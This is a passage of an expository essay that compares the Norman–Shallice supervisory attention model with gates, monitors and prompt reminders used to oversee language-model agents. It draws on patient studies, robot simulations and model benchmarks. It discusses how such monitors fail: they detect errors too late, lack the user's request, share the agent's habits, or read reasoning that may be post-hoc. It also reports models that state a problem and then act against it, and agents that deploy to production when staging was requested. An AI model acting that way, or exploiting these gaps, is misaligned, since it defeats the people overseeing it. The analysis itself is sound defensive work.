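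The evidence does not fit a single supervisory system very well. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a study of 60 patients, 30 of them with frontal damage. None used objects that the researchers left nearby. Three of the frontal patients used objects handed to them, and 12 used objects that appeared while they were describing everyday activities. Utilisation behaviour is therefore far from universal after frontal damage, and it can also follow damage to deeper structures such as the thalamus. Some patients who show it perform normally on tests of inhibition such as the Stroop test. Estimates of how often it occurs in frontotemporal dementia, a disease that affects the frontal lobes, range from 80% of patients in one study to none in another, perhaps partly because the patients differed in age and in how severe their disease was.

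Perseveration also takes more than one form. Cooper and Shallice discuss a patient, HG, who tended to repeat a single action over and over, such as cutting sticky tape to wrap a gift. Another patient, FK, tended to repeat steps completed earlier in the task, such as adding milk to tea. If damage can cause one of these problems without the other, the supervisory system probably has several parts, and a single failure is too simple an explanation for all frontal patients.

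### The little person in the head

Baddeley defended the homunculus as a label for a problem that somebody still had to solve. The psychologist Alan Allport was more critical in *The ups and downs of cognitive psychology*, comparing the supervisory system to "some obliging Auntie" who comes when the children are doing something unusual or dangerous. He objected that nobody had explained what the system did or how, and that its only known property was limited capacity. He considered the theory too vague for any experiment to refute and concluded that, for now, the system had no more place in science than fairies.

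Norman and Shallice had tried to avoid this problem. They agreed with much of Allport's 1980 criticism of theories in which one central processor with limited capacity does everything, and they left most of the work to the schemas. This gave the supervisor less to do. They described how it acts on schemas but said little about what happens inside it.

*The Central Executive System*, a philosophical paper, separates two objections that often go under the same name. The first is that no such system exists, because no single region of the brain carries out all its functions. The paper accepts the point about regions but cites evidence that the prefrontal cortex controls activity elsewhere in the brain. For example, when researchers cooled this area in monkeys, activity fell in another region and the monkeys' working memory got worse. The second is that the system explains nothing, since "the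 supervisor chose" restates what needs explaining. Brain recordings alone cannot answer the second objection. Answering it also requires dividing the supervisor into processes simple enough to describe without assuming another intelligent agent inside.

In *The domain of supervisory processes and temporal organization of behaviour*, Shallice and Burgess (1996) argued that new situations require several types of process, and they distinguished eight. Some of their evidence came from tests that yield more than one score. In the Hayling test, for example, people complete sentences first with sensible words and then with words that make no sense. Patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on such measures, but their scores on different measures are only weakly related. If the supervisory system were a single process, damage to it should have lowered the scores together.

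Shallice (2004), in *The Fractionation of Supervisory Control*, proposed that the left prefrontal cortex adjusts lower-level systems, while the right checks that behaviour fits the goals of the task. Cooper (2010), in *Cognitive Control*, describes a later version with four processes, based on patients with damage to small, known areas of the brain.

| Process | What it does | Part of the prefrontal cortex | Effect of damage |
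|---|---|---|---|
| Task-setting | Sets up the current task | Left side | More errors early in a task, but not later |
| Monitoring | Checks performance | Right side | Trouble avoiding capture errors and judging the passage of time |
| Energization | Builds up enough activation for a response | Upper middle | Slow responses on many kinds of task |
| Attentiveness | Keeps attention on the task | Lower middle | Errors after a change of task, and losing hold of the current rule |

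These findings show that parts of the supervisor can fail separately, but they do not show how each part works. Sexton and Cooper went further by building a program that generates random digits. Its lower level proposes a digit by applying a schema such as "add 3" to the previous one, while links between neighbouring digits supply the habit of counting. A proposed digit then waits in a buffer, where a monitoring process can reject it under any of three rules:

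- the program remembers producing the digit recently
- the digit is one more or one less than the previous digit
- the digit and the two before it are equally spaced

When monitoring rejects a digit, it also removes the current schema, and a task-setting process picks another more or less at random.

Suppose the program has produced 0, 2 and 5, and the current schema is "add 3". The schema favours 8, while the counting habit favours 6. The 8 reaches the threshold first, but monitoring rejects it because 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced. Task-setting then picks "subtract 2", which favours 3, but 6 is still active and reaches the threshold before 3. Monitoring would reject 6 as well, because it follows 5, but if time runs out first, the program answers 6.

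Sexton and Cooper set the program's parameters to match people's performance under one condition, then varied only the time allowed for each digit. With less time, the program counted more, as people do. This is good evidence that slow supervision would be enough to explain the effect, although people working quickly might also lack some other mental resource. Similarly, if a gate runs a call because nobody has reviewed it in time, a habitual mistake goes through just as the 6 did.

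No part of this program needs a homunculus, or little person, but Sexton and Cooper wrote its three rules themselves. They acknowledge that task-setting in very complex tasks may involve problem solving and planning. They can explain random digit generation without a homunculus, but not yet a decision about how to cut a company's server costs. A gate has the same limit. Its designers can write a rule against deleting the customer database, but they usually send less obvious cases to a reviewer because they cannot write a rule for them.

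Researchers also disagree about which processes the supervisor contains. Cooper describes a study in which 137 people completed nine simple tests and five more complex ones. The results favoured three related but separable abilities: inhibiting responses, shifting between tasks and updating memory. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* also replaces the central executive with three interacting components. Cooper calls the full set of proposals "something of a menagerie" and notes that dividing the homunculus raises the new question of what controls the control processes.

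Control may not need special processes at all. Cooper describes a model of the Stroop test in which reading the word and naming the ink colour compete according to how useful each has been in the past. Together with ordinary memory retrieval, this competition reproduces a range of human results. Allport similarly argued that a network can settle into a consistent state without anything supervising it. This is a serious alternative to a supervisory system for the Stroop test, where people already know both responses, but it is less convincing for planning, where they may have to construct a response they have never made before.

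### Slips in routine tasks

Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, who had filmed HH at breakfast, objected to the theory's explanation of slips. The theory held that routine tasks need no supervision, yet it blamed slips in those tasks on a distracted or damaged supervisory system. If people can make coffee without supervision, losing it should not make them put butter in the mug. They suggested instead that the fault lay within routine control, whose own top-down control of the action had weakened.

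Cooper and Shallice listed this among four weaknesses of the original theory and conceded part of it. The theory had left goals to the supervisory system, but their program made goals part of the routine system, as Schwartz and colleagues had recommended. Their simulation of the patient HH also weakened top-down influence within the routine system and left out the supervisory system. They still relied on the supervisory system for unfamiliar situations and for more sophisticated ways of noticing and correcting errors.

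The simulation shows that a failure in routine control could cause such errors on its own, but not that it caused HH's. In their account, either a source schema or the supervisory system can activate a schema from the top down, so losing either might lead to the same slip. *Order and disorder in everyday action* (Cooper, 2002) still treated the existence of several control systems as an open question. Schwartz later worked on the problem with Cooper and Shallice, and *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living* (Cooper et al., 2005) used one model to compare three explanations, one of which combined weaker top-down activation with stronger triggering by the surroundings.

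Botvinick and Plaut suggest that even the most routine activities may need some attentional control. This is easier to reconcile with the five conditions if "routine" describes an action in a particular situation rather than the action itself. Making coffee usually needs no supervision, but it may when someone who always adds sugar makes it for a guest who takes none.

Schwartz and colleagues' objection suggests a remedy other than more review. If an agent deploys to production because the request to use staging has lost influence over its choice of action, a gate can only catch the mistake after the model has produced the wrong call. Repeating the request just before the deployment step might prevent the mistake, and developers could test this by comparing how often agents choose the wrong target with and without the reminder.

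## Influencing an action versus blocking it

A reminder just before the deployment step would make the right tool call more likely, but it could not stop the wrong one. The supervisory system in Norman and Shallice's theory has the same limit, since it only raises or lowers activation. A software gate can block a tool call. This is probably the most important difference between the theory and the software, though being able to block an action is not always an advantage.

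### Why the supervisor has no veto

Norman and Shallice wrote that their theory neither required nor allowed direct attentional control of selection. They wanted a single variable, activation, to represent all priorities, and a veto would have needed a second kind of signal. A strong enough trigger can therefore outweigh the supervisor's influence. When people try to concentrate on one task while other words reach them on a second channel, some words still intrude, such as their own name or a word that experimenters have paired with an electric shock. Norman and Shallice explained that the triggers for these words supplied more activation than deliberate attention did, and they compared the intrusions to capture errors.

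Norman and Shallice also cited a 1978 experiment in which McLean and Shulman directed people's attention to a possible signal and then distracted them. Some bias towards the signal remained. Norman and Shallice thought this fitted better with a supervisor that biases processing than with one that selects it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because unwanted actions could also intrude if the supervisor had a veto but used it too late.

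Norman and Shallice distinguished the effort of holding back a habit from the "mandated decision" to do so. The decision remains in place even when the person isn't attending to it, so when attention lapses, someone can carry out a step they had decided to skip without having changed their mind.

### The deployment example with a supervisor

In the deployment example, production was selected with a value of 0.65, above the threshold of 0.6, while staging, the intended target, had a value of 0.55. The table shows the effect of adding a supervisor that raises staging's value and lowers production's by the same amount.

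| What the supervisor or gate does | Staging | Production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.65 | Production runs |
| Bias of 0.03 each way | 0.58 | 0.62 | Production runs |
| Bias of 0.10 each way | 0.65 | 0.55 | Staging runs |
| Bias of 0.10 that lapses before selection | 0.55 | 0.65 | Production runs |
| Block on production, no bias | 0.55 | 0.65 | Neither runs |

To put staging ahead, the bias must raise staging's activation and lower production's by more than 0.05 each. Finding this threshold requires measuring both activations. Stronger cues for production would raise it. If they added another 0.25 to production's activation, a bias of 0.10 each way would still leave production ahead, 0.80 to 0.65.

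In a fuller model, activation would take several cycles to drift back after the supervisor lapses, so a very short lapse might do no harm. But once production has been selected, it keeps running after the supervisor recovers unless something actively switches it off.

If the gate recognises the call as a deployment to production, it blocks the call whether the activation is 0.61 or 0.99. However, the block does not raise the activation of staging, which is still below its threshold. With a language model, the rejection message becomes part of the context for the next call. If the message explains that the user asked for staging, the gate has blocked one call and influenced the next. A bare refusal gives the model less information, and it may request the same deployment again.

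### A robot with a supervisory system

In 1999, roboticists applying the theory reported that robots built from competing behaviours suffered from capture errors and perseveration, and suggested a supervisory system as a remedy. In related work that year, researchers studied how a person could help a robot recover from a capture error without repairing it.

Garforth, McHale and Meehan (2006) describe a simulated robot with such a system in *Executive attention, task selection and attention-based learning*. The robot's controller had about 700 artificial neurons in a 2004 version and about 1,000 in 2006. The robot had two sonar sensors for obstacles, eight smell sensors, two wheels and a gripper. Its task was to find food, pick it up, carry it home and put it down.

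Small neural networks served as schemas for behaviours such as "orient to food" and "orient to home". A contention scheduler modelled on the basal ganglia resolved conflicts between schemas separately for each wheel and the gripper. For example, moving forward and turning left are compatible at the right wheel but not at the left, so the scheduler has to choose one of them for the left wheel.

Shallice had divided the supervisor's work into monitoring, modulating and generating new plans. Garforth and colleagues built the first two functions and supplied the plan themselves, so the robot did not have to generate one. The monitor compared the behaviours favoured by the surroundings, the planned behaviour and the behaviour the scheduler had selected. If the selected behaviour was not the planned one, the monitor alerted the modulator, which weakened the unwanted behaviour and strengthened the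 intended one. Garforth and colleagues stress that this is "a biasing mechanism, not a deterministic mechanism".

To distract the robot, the experimenters put down more food while it was carrying the first piece home. The scheduler selected "orient to food" instead of the planned "orient to home". The monitor detected the mismatch, the modulator suppressed the unwanted behaviour, and the robot continued home. In the 2004 version, the unwanted behaviour reached one of the motors for less than 0.1 seconds, so even the undamaged supervisor corrected this error only after it had begun.

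The 2006 robot also learned from being corrected. Activity in the modulator made "orient to home" inhibit "orient to food" more strongly, and after two to three seconds the robot could ignore the food without supervision. When the researchers moved the food closer, the robot needed another short burst of supervision before it could ignore the food at that distance.

### Detecting without acting, and acting too late

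Garforth and colleagues then disabled parts of the supervisor to imitate brain damage. When they cut the connection from the modulator to the scheduler, the monitor still detected the error, but the correction never reached the scheduler and the robot went to the new food. In the 2006 version, learning made this worse because the learning signal arrived while the wrong behaviour was in control, which reinforced the error.

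In another test, the monitor had no access to how active a behaviour was until the scheduler selected it, so it could detect "orient to food" only once that behaviour was already in control. The modulator then suppressed the behaviour, the monitor no longer detected a problem, and the suppression stopped. But the food was still there, so the scheduler selected the same behaviour again. The robot moved jerkily, switching back and forth between the food and home. It eventually learned to ignore the food, but this took more than eight seconds instead of two or three.

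They also varied what other information the monitor received. It treated every behaviour as an error when it had no access to the plan. When it had no access to the scheduler's choice, it detected no errors, and the robot went to the food. A gate could fail in similar ways if its reviewer has not seen the user's request or does not receive the call from the harness.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one simulated robot with one task and one kind of distraction. Garforth and colleagues regard the robot's resemblance to human patients as support for their model, but they have compared its switching back and forth to utilisation behaviour, perseveration and akinesia (an inability to act). A result that resembles three different disorders does not match any of them very convincingly. The tests are more useful as engineering, because they show that a supervisor can detect an error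 too late, or detect it in time but lack the power to stop it.

The robot's brief turn towards the food did no harm because it could turn back, but a deleted database may be gone before any monitor responds. Correcting an action after it starts is good enough when the action begins gradually or a user can undo it, as with edits to files that have saved copies. An irreversible call needs a check that runs before the call and can stop it. A reminder that works 99 times in 100 is poor protection for a customer database, though it may be fine for file edits.

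### When a block does harm

Garforth and colleagues did not give their supervisor a veto because one that could guarantee the intended behaviour might override responses that the surroundings had triggered strongly and appropriately, such as avoiding a collision. A robot on its way home should still swerve when something is in its path. Because the supervisor only biases the choice of action, a strong enough trigger can still prevail. This lets the robot avoid a wall, but it also lets food divert the robot from the intended behaviour.

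Agents can face the same problem. Suppose a new software version in production is losing customer orders, and the agent requests a rollback, which redeploys the previous version. A gate that blocks every deployment to production also blocks the rollback, and the losses continue until a person responds. A block can also leave a job half finished. If an agent has switched off the old payment service and the gate blocks the call that starts the new one, customers cannot pay.

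Robotic wheelchairs had a related problem in the 1990s. In crowds, the automatic system often stopped the chair or steered it against the user's wishes, and the user usually had to disable the safety features temporarily to get through. A system that wrongly blocks actions too often may therefore provide no protection, because users turn it off.

These cases do not show that biasing an action is generally safer than blocking it. Collision avoidance should take priority because designers built it for emergencies, but a language model may strongly favour a command without any such justification. A designer could keep the block and allow exceptions, such as a rollback to the last working version, but would have to foresee each emergency.

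### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a more general solution when refusing a command is not enough. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes a design with three parts. A high-performance controller that is not guaranteed to be safe normally runs the system. A simpler, safer controller is the backup, and a safety monitor selects which of the two runs the system.

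*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. A small, verified piece of software ensures that the fast program only rearranges the items, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

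For a physical system, it may be impossible to determine whether a command is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the system would still be within its stability limits after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one could handle.

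The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright, which the simple controller cannot recover if the pole tips too far. They could estimate the safe range mathematically for the pendulum, but for a wheeled rover they set limits on variables such as speed and distance from obstacles. In both systems, the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural network. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable, much as the damaged robot kept switching between food and home.

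Norman and Shallice's supervisory system has more information than the routines it influences, whereas the reserve controller in Simplex is less capable than the one it replaces. Engineers trust the reserve controller because it is simple enough to verify. A gate with fixed rules is closer to the Simplex monitor, while a reviewer who considers the whole request is closer to the supervisory system.

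The design is hard to transfer to language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the transfer as an open question, because agents fail through errors in probabilistic reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. The safety limit is also hard to define. Engineers can calculate whether a pole will fall, but not whether a deployment is what the user wanted. A mistaken deployment to production might leave every server running normally, so a monitor that checked only the servers would not block it.

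*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a similar gate for changes that an agent tries to make to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of what a change means is still probabilistic, so a block is only as reliable as the judgement that triggers it.

Blocking and takeover can also work together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests restricting individual actions after a local violation and handing over to the safe controller in more serious cases, such as when the system is near a safety boundary. In the deployment example, the gate could block the single call to production. If a bad version went live anyway, a simple, tested script could take over and restore the previous one while the gate kept blocking the agent's own deployments to production.

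### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish between control and oversight, which regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. They use "control" to mean operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the policy level, and it detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to prevent the next one. It can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control. For example, an alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour achieves little if that person cannot intervene, just as the robot's monitor achieved nothing once its corrections could not reach the scheduler.

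Under these definitions, a gate and a reminder are both control, because both act before the tool call runs. Manheim and Homewood also count as control the standing instructions in a model's prompt and training that discourages certain outputs. A mechanism called "control" may therefore be able to block an action, or may only make it less likely.

The classification also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of factory inspectors who reject faulty products. Their inspection could be control within one larger system, or oversight of a separate production line. Manheim and Homewood say that managers should state clearly which method they use and how it achieves its purpose. A company's assurance that a person "oversees" an agent is not very informative until the company specifies what that person can stop, and when.

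Control needs either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement, and it fails when harm happens faster than people can understand and react. Oversight after the event depends on noticing the failure and being able to reverse it. For example, a bank that misses a fraudulent payment at first can sometimes reverse it later.

Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often do not understand the effects. They do not test this claim experimentally, and it seems too pessimistic for some tool calls. A reviewer may be unable to predict what a new version will do but can still see that the user asked the agent to deploy to staging and it is about to deploy to production. Stopping that call does little harm. Someone who finds the mistake in a log the next morning can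 restore the old version but cannot recall an email that the release sent to every customer.

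## Whether a language-model agent already has both levels

A gate outside the agent matters less if the model inside it can already catch its own habitual mistakes. In *Automatic Minds*, Giuseppe Riva, Brenda Wiederhold and Fabrizia Mantovani argue that it cannot, because a language model has only the lower of Norman and Shallice's two levels. Tests on recent models support part of this claim. The models often give a habitual answer when the question calls for a different one, but some also point out the mistake and then make it anyway.

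### The argument in four premises

Riva and colleagues start from hypnosis, which on their account weakens the supervisory system and leaves contention scheduling intact. A hypnotised person can carry out complex actions without judging whether they make sense. The argument that language models are in a similar state has four premises:

1. A model produces each token, which is a word or part of a word, in a single pass through its network, with no separate step for deliberation.
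2. The network's attention mechanism makes different parts of the context compete for influence over the output, and this competition is contention scheduling.
3. No further layer checks whether the output suits the wider goal.
4. The user's prompt can stand in for that layer, for instance by telling the model to think step by step, but this structure comes from outside the model.

A single pass through the network produces each token, but a tool call consists of many tokens, and the model takes in the earlier ones when it produces the later ones. If it writes out reasoning first, it may make thousands of passes before it requests the call. Premise 1 therefore leaves open whether deliberation can happen across tokens.

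### Attention mixes information

Attention is the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. For each earlier token i, the network computes a score s, turns the scores into weights w, and adds up the information v from all the tokens in proportion to those weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ

In an invented example, the word "staging" in the user's request has a score of 2 and a production address in a settings file has a score of 1. If these were the only two tokens, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The weights always add up to 1, so the tokens do compete, but as pieces of information rather than as actions. The production address still contributes about a quarter of the result, whereas a schema that loses in contention scheduling does not act at all. Elsewhere, Riva and colleagues describe each token as "a weighted integration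 of the preceding context", which is a better description of attention than selection is.

Something closer to selection happens at the end of each pass. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding program picks one. When an agent writes a deployment command, the choice of action may depend on the token that names the target. Unlike contention scheduling, this step has no threshold, so the model always produces a token, even when the most likely one has a low probability.

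*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured this kind of competition directly. The researchers asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. They made each model answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Six of the seven gave walking the higher probability on all six wordings of the question, with average odds of at least nine to one. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, gave driving the higher probability.

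They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. Mentioning the car wash shifted the odds towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance, but a short distance still made walking more likely. This resembles the earlier deployment example, where activation from the task and activation from cues add up, and the action with the larger total is selected. The result gives some support for treating a model's choice of output as contention scheduling, though many statistical systems also add up evidence this way.

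### When the habitual answer is wrong

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave a text version of the Stroop test to 54 models with downloadable weights. Each colour word came with a written label that stood in for the ink colour, and the models had to name the colour on the label and ignore the word. They were right 92.6% of the time when the word and the label agreed, but 55.5% of the time when they conflicted. In an earlier study that used words printed in colour, people's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

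The effect was much weaker in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict added only about 4 percentage points more errors than it did for people, and the uncertainty range included zero. Hou and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT, so the Stroop result applies mostly to small models. The same is true of a similar result in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), where a prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning and the old meaning continued to interfere.

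Altered riddles are harder for the large models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days gives the answer. The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and gave six questions to each of 100 people.

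| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always looked for a trick that was no longer there. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Botvinick and Plaut's network had shown the same relationship, adding more coffee-making steps when making tea the more it had practised making coffee. The link with memorisation is the clearest sign in these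 experiments that language models make something like capture errors.

Earlier models behaved similarly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that every model it tested did better on classic puzzles than on versions with obvious answers, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that models gave stock solutions to altered puzzles that those solutions no longer fitted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score shows that a newer model can largely avoid the problem. But a stronger model is not always safer, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the altered riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

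Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer. That is doubtful for at least one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that its thinking can't be turned off. For the other models, the scores mostly measure how they perform when they answer straight away.

### Step-by-step reasoning as supervision

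Riva and colleagues discount written reasoning because each step comes from the same pattern-matching as any other output. That objection would also rule out Sexton and Cooper's supervisor for generating random digits, which consisted of simple automatic processes. The test should be whether the reasoning changes the answer when habit would lead to the wrong one.

Turning thinking on and off in the same model gives a fairly direct test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. With thinking on, GPT-5 correctly answered 38 questions it had missed with thinking off, and missed 3 it had answered correctly. Claude Opus 4 gained 33 and lost 7. Thinking corrected more errors than it introduced in both models, but most of these questions do not trigger a strong habit that leads to a wrong answer.

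The benefit of thinking is less consistent on questions that do. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 of them, such as whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. In some categories it lowered the score, by as much as 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on questions about everyday physics. Each category has only five questions, so one or two of them may account for these swings. Tang also had no human scores for comparison.

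*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without thinking on 80 altered puzzles, and thinking often made their scores worse. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 64.5% to 38.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at about 66%. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changed. A thinking model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and used the Fibonacci sequence to calculate a growing population.

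Simply cutting the reasoning short is not a good remedy. When Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a small thinking budget, its accuracy on altered competition math problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

Written reasoning can therefore act as a supervisor, and in the newer models it does more good than harm overall. But it can also repeat the model's habitual response instead of correcting it, and then longer reasoning only produces a more elaborate version of the usual answer.

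### Models that point out the mistake and make it

Riva and colleagues concede that models have some ability to monitor themselves, though they call it implicit and poorly calibrated. They describe the problem as "less a complete architectural absence" than a lack of reliable self-evaluation. Premise 3 therefore doesn't hold as stated, and the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a model's supervision is unreliable. A designer would have to add a missing supervisor from outside, but if the supervisor is only weak, the model may already produce useful signals that nothing acts on.

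Confidence is one such signal. Hou and colleagues asked models general-knowledge questions and had them rate how sure they were. They then calculated how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.71 for people. The probabilities behind the answers scored 0.76 in the 41 models where the researchers could read them reliably. The models' probabilities therefore contained usable information about their errors that was mostly missing from their stated confidence. Hou and colleagues point out that this does not show that a model uses the information to control what it does.

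Other models state the problem outright but answer the request anyway. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible as described, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Identified the problem and refused | Identified the problem but did the task | Did the task without objecting |
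|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |

GLM-5.1 identified the problem in most cases, but it went ahead more often than it refused. In this it resembled Garforth and colleagues' robot when corrections could not reach the scheduler. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often supply the relevant fact once the misleading task was removed, which means that many of the failures did not come from ignorance.

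We can infer little about everyday use from these percentages, because the researchers kept the requests that made a strong model fail. The percentages are more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 10 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about 4 points more often than GPT-5.4, so newer versions are improving.

### The prompt as a temporary supervisor

Premise 4 has good support, but the supervision it describes is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question with a prompt that set out a structured way to reason. With that prompt alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside each of two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

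The instructions behaved like the bias in Norman and Shallice's theory, which can decide a close competition between schemas but cannot block a schema outright. A prompt is also an unusual supervisory system because it contains the triggers as well. For example, "wash my car" should determine the answer, but "100 metres away" in the same sentence triggers the wrong one.

This problem is probably worse for a deployed agent. After a hundred tool calls, its context consists mostly of files and command output, and the user's request to deploy to staging is a small part near the beginning. The car wash trials did not test such an agent, but they strengthen the case for a reminder just before the deployment step.

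### Rules the agent consults before it acts

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose building supervision into the agent's own reasoning. They borrow from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which is close to Norman and Shallice's two levels. Before each consequential action, the agent goes through four stages:

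1. It states the action it intends to take.
2. It reviews the rules that apply to that action.
3. It reasons in writing about whether the action complies with them.
4. It proceeds, corrects the action and checks again, or escalates to a person.

The rules come in four layers. The examples are from the test case, a group of agents that order stock for a supermarket chain.

| Layer | Where it applies | Example |
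|---|---|---|
| Global | Every agent | No irreversible action without a person's confirmation |
| Workflow | All agents on one process | A person must approve orders above $10,000 |
| Agent | One agent | The forecasting agent may read data but not change it |
| Situational | Temporarily, under certain conditions | During a supply disruption, a person reviews every change of supplier |

An action must satisfy every applicable layer, and if two rules conflict, the higher layer takes precedence. This keeps a local rule from loosening a general one, but it also makes exceptions difficult. If a global rule forbids deployments to production without approval, a situational rule cannot permit an unapproved emergency rollback.

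Software outside the model selects the relevant rules and adds them to the prompt before each call, but the judgement happens inside the model. Bandara and colleagues tried this in four scenarios with ten differently worded inputs each, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. The check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. In one scenario, an agent about to order $45,000 of stock was supposed to escalate the decision, and it did so in nine of ten runs.

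The two errors are the most informative part of the test. In both, the agent had the right rules and correctly described how the action conflicted with them, but still reached the wrong conclusion, so more rules would not have prevented the errors. Wu and colleagues found the same failure with their impossible requests.

Forty runs are also too few to establish how reliable the method is, since a true success rate anywhere from about 83% to 99% would fit the result. Bandara and colleagues claim that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an external constraint, but they did not test an external gate on the same scenarios. They rely mainly on research showing that people follow rules more reliably when they accept the reasons for them. They acknowledge that a model does not absorb rules this way and has to reread them each time. For applications that need certainty, they recommend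 adding a fixed enforcement layer outside the model as a backup.

An agent could instead have a planner and a separate monitor. One call to a model proposes a step, and a second call checks it before the agent acts, much as in Sexton and Cooper's program. The monitor can be given the user's request and the proposed step but not the planner's reasoning. If that reasoning has drifted from staging to production, a monitor that hasn't seen it is more likely to catch that the step doesn't match the request. The monitor may still have the same habits as the planner, particularly if both calls go to the same model.

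### What each supervisor can see

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the boundary between a model and the software that runs it as a design choice. Functions such as permissions, retries and stopping rules can sit on either side. When they sit in the software, developers can inspect and change them without retraining the model. But everything then has to cross the boundary as text, so the software never receives anything the model doesn't write down, and small changes to the format can change the agent's behaviour.

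| Type of supervisor | What it can see | What it can do | Errors it is likely to share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check in the agent's own reasoning | The whole context and the rules in the prompt | Change the next call, or decide to escalate | Nearly all, since the same model reads the same context |
| Separate monitor inside the agent | Whatever the designer passes to it | Reject a step before it becomes a tool call | Habits of the model, if it is the same one |
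| Gate with fixed rules | The exact call, its target and its parameters | Block the call | Few, but it fails where nobody wrote a rule |
| Gate with a model as reviewer | The call and as much of the context as the designer provides | Block or escalate the call | False information in the context, and habits common to many models |

An inner supervisor can compare several possible actions before the agent requests any of them, and it may have information that never appears in the call, such as a plan to rebuild a table after deleting it. An outer gate receives the call that will run, even if the agent's reasoning described something else. It could also read that reasoning, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that written reasoning may be a plausible account made up after the fact.

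The boundary is also moving, because models trained on the results of long sequences of tool calls learn for themselves when to retry, what to remember and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this will make agents more capable but leave fewer points where outside software can intervene. An outer gate can still stop the final call, but less of what led up to that call will be visible from outside the model.

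### Errors that both would make

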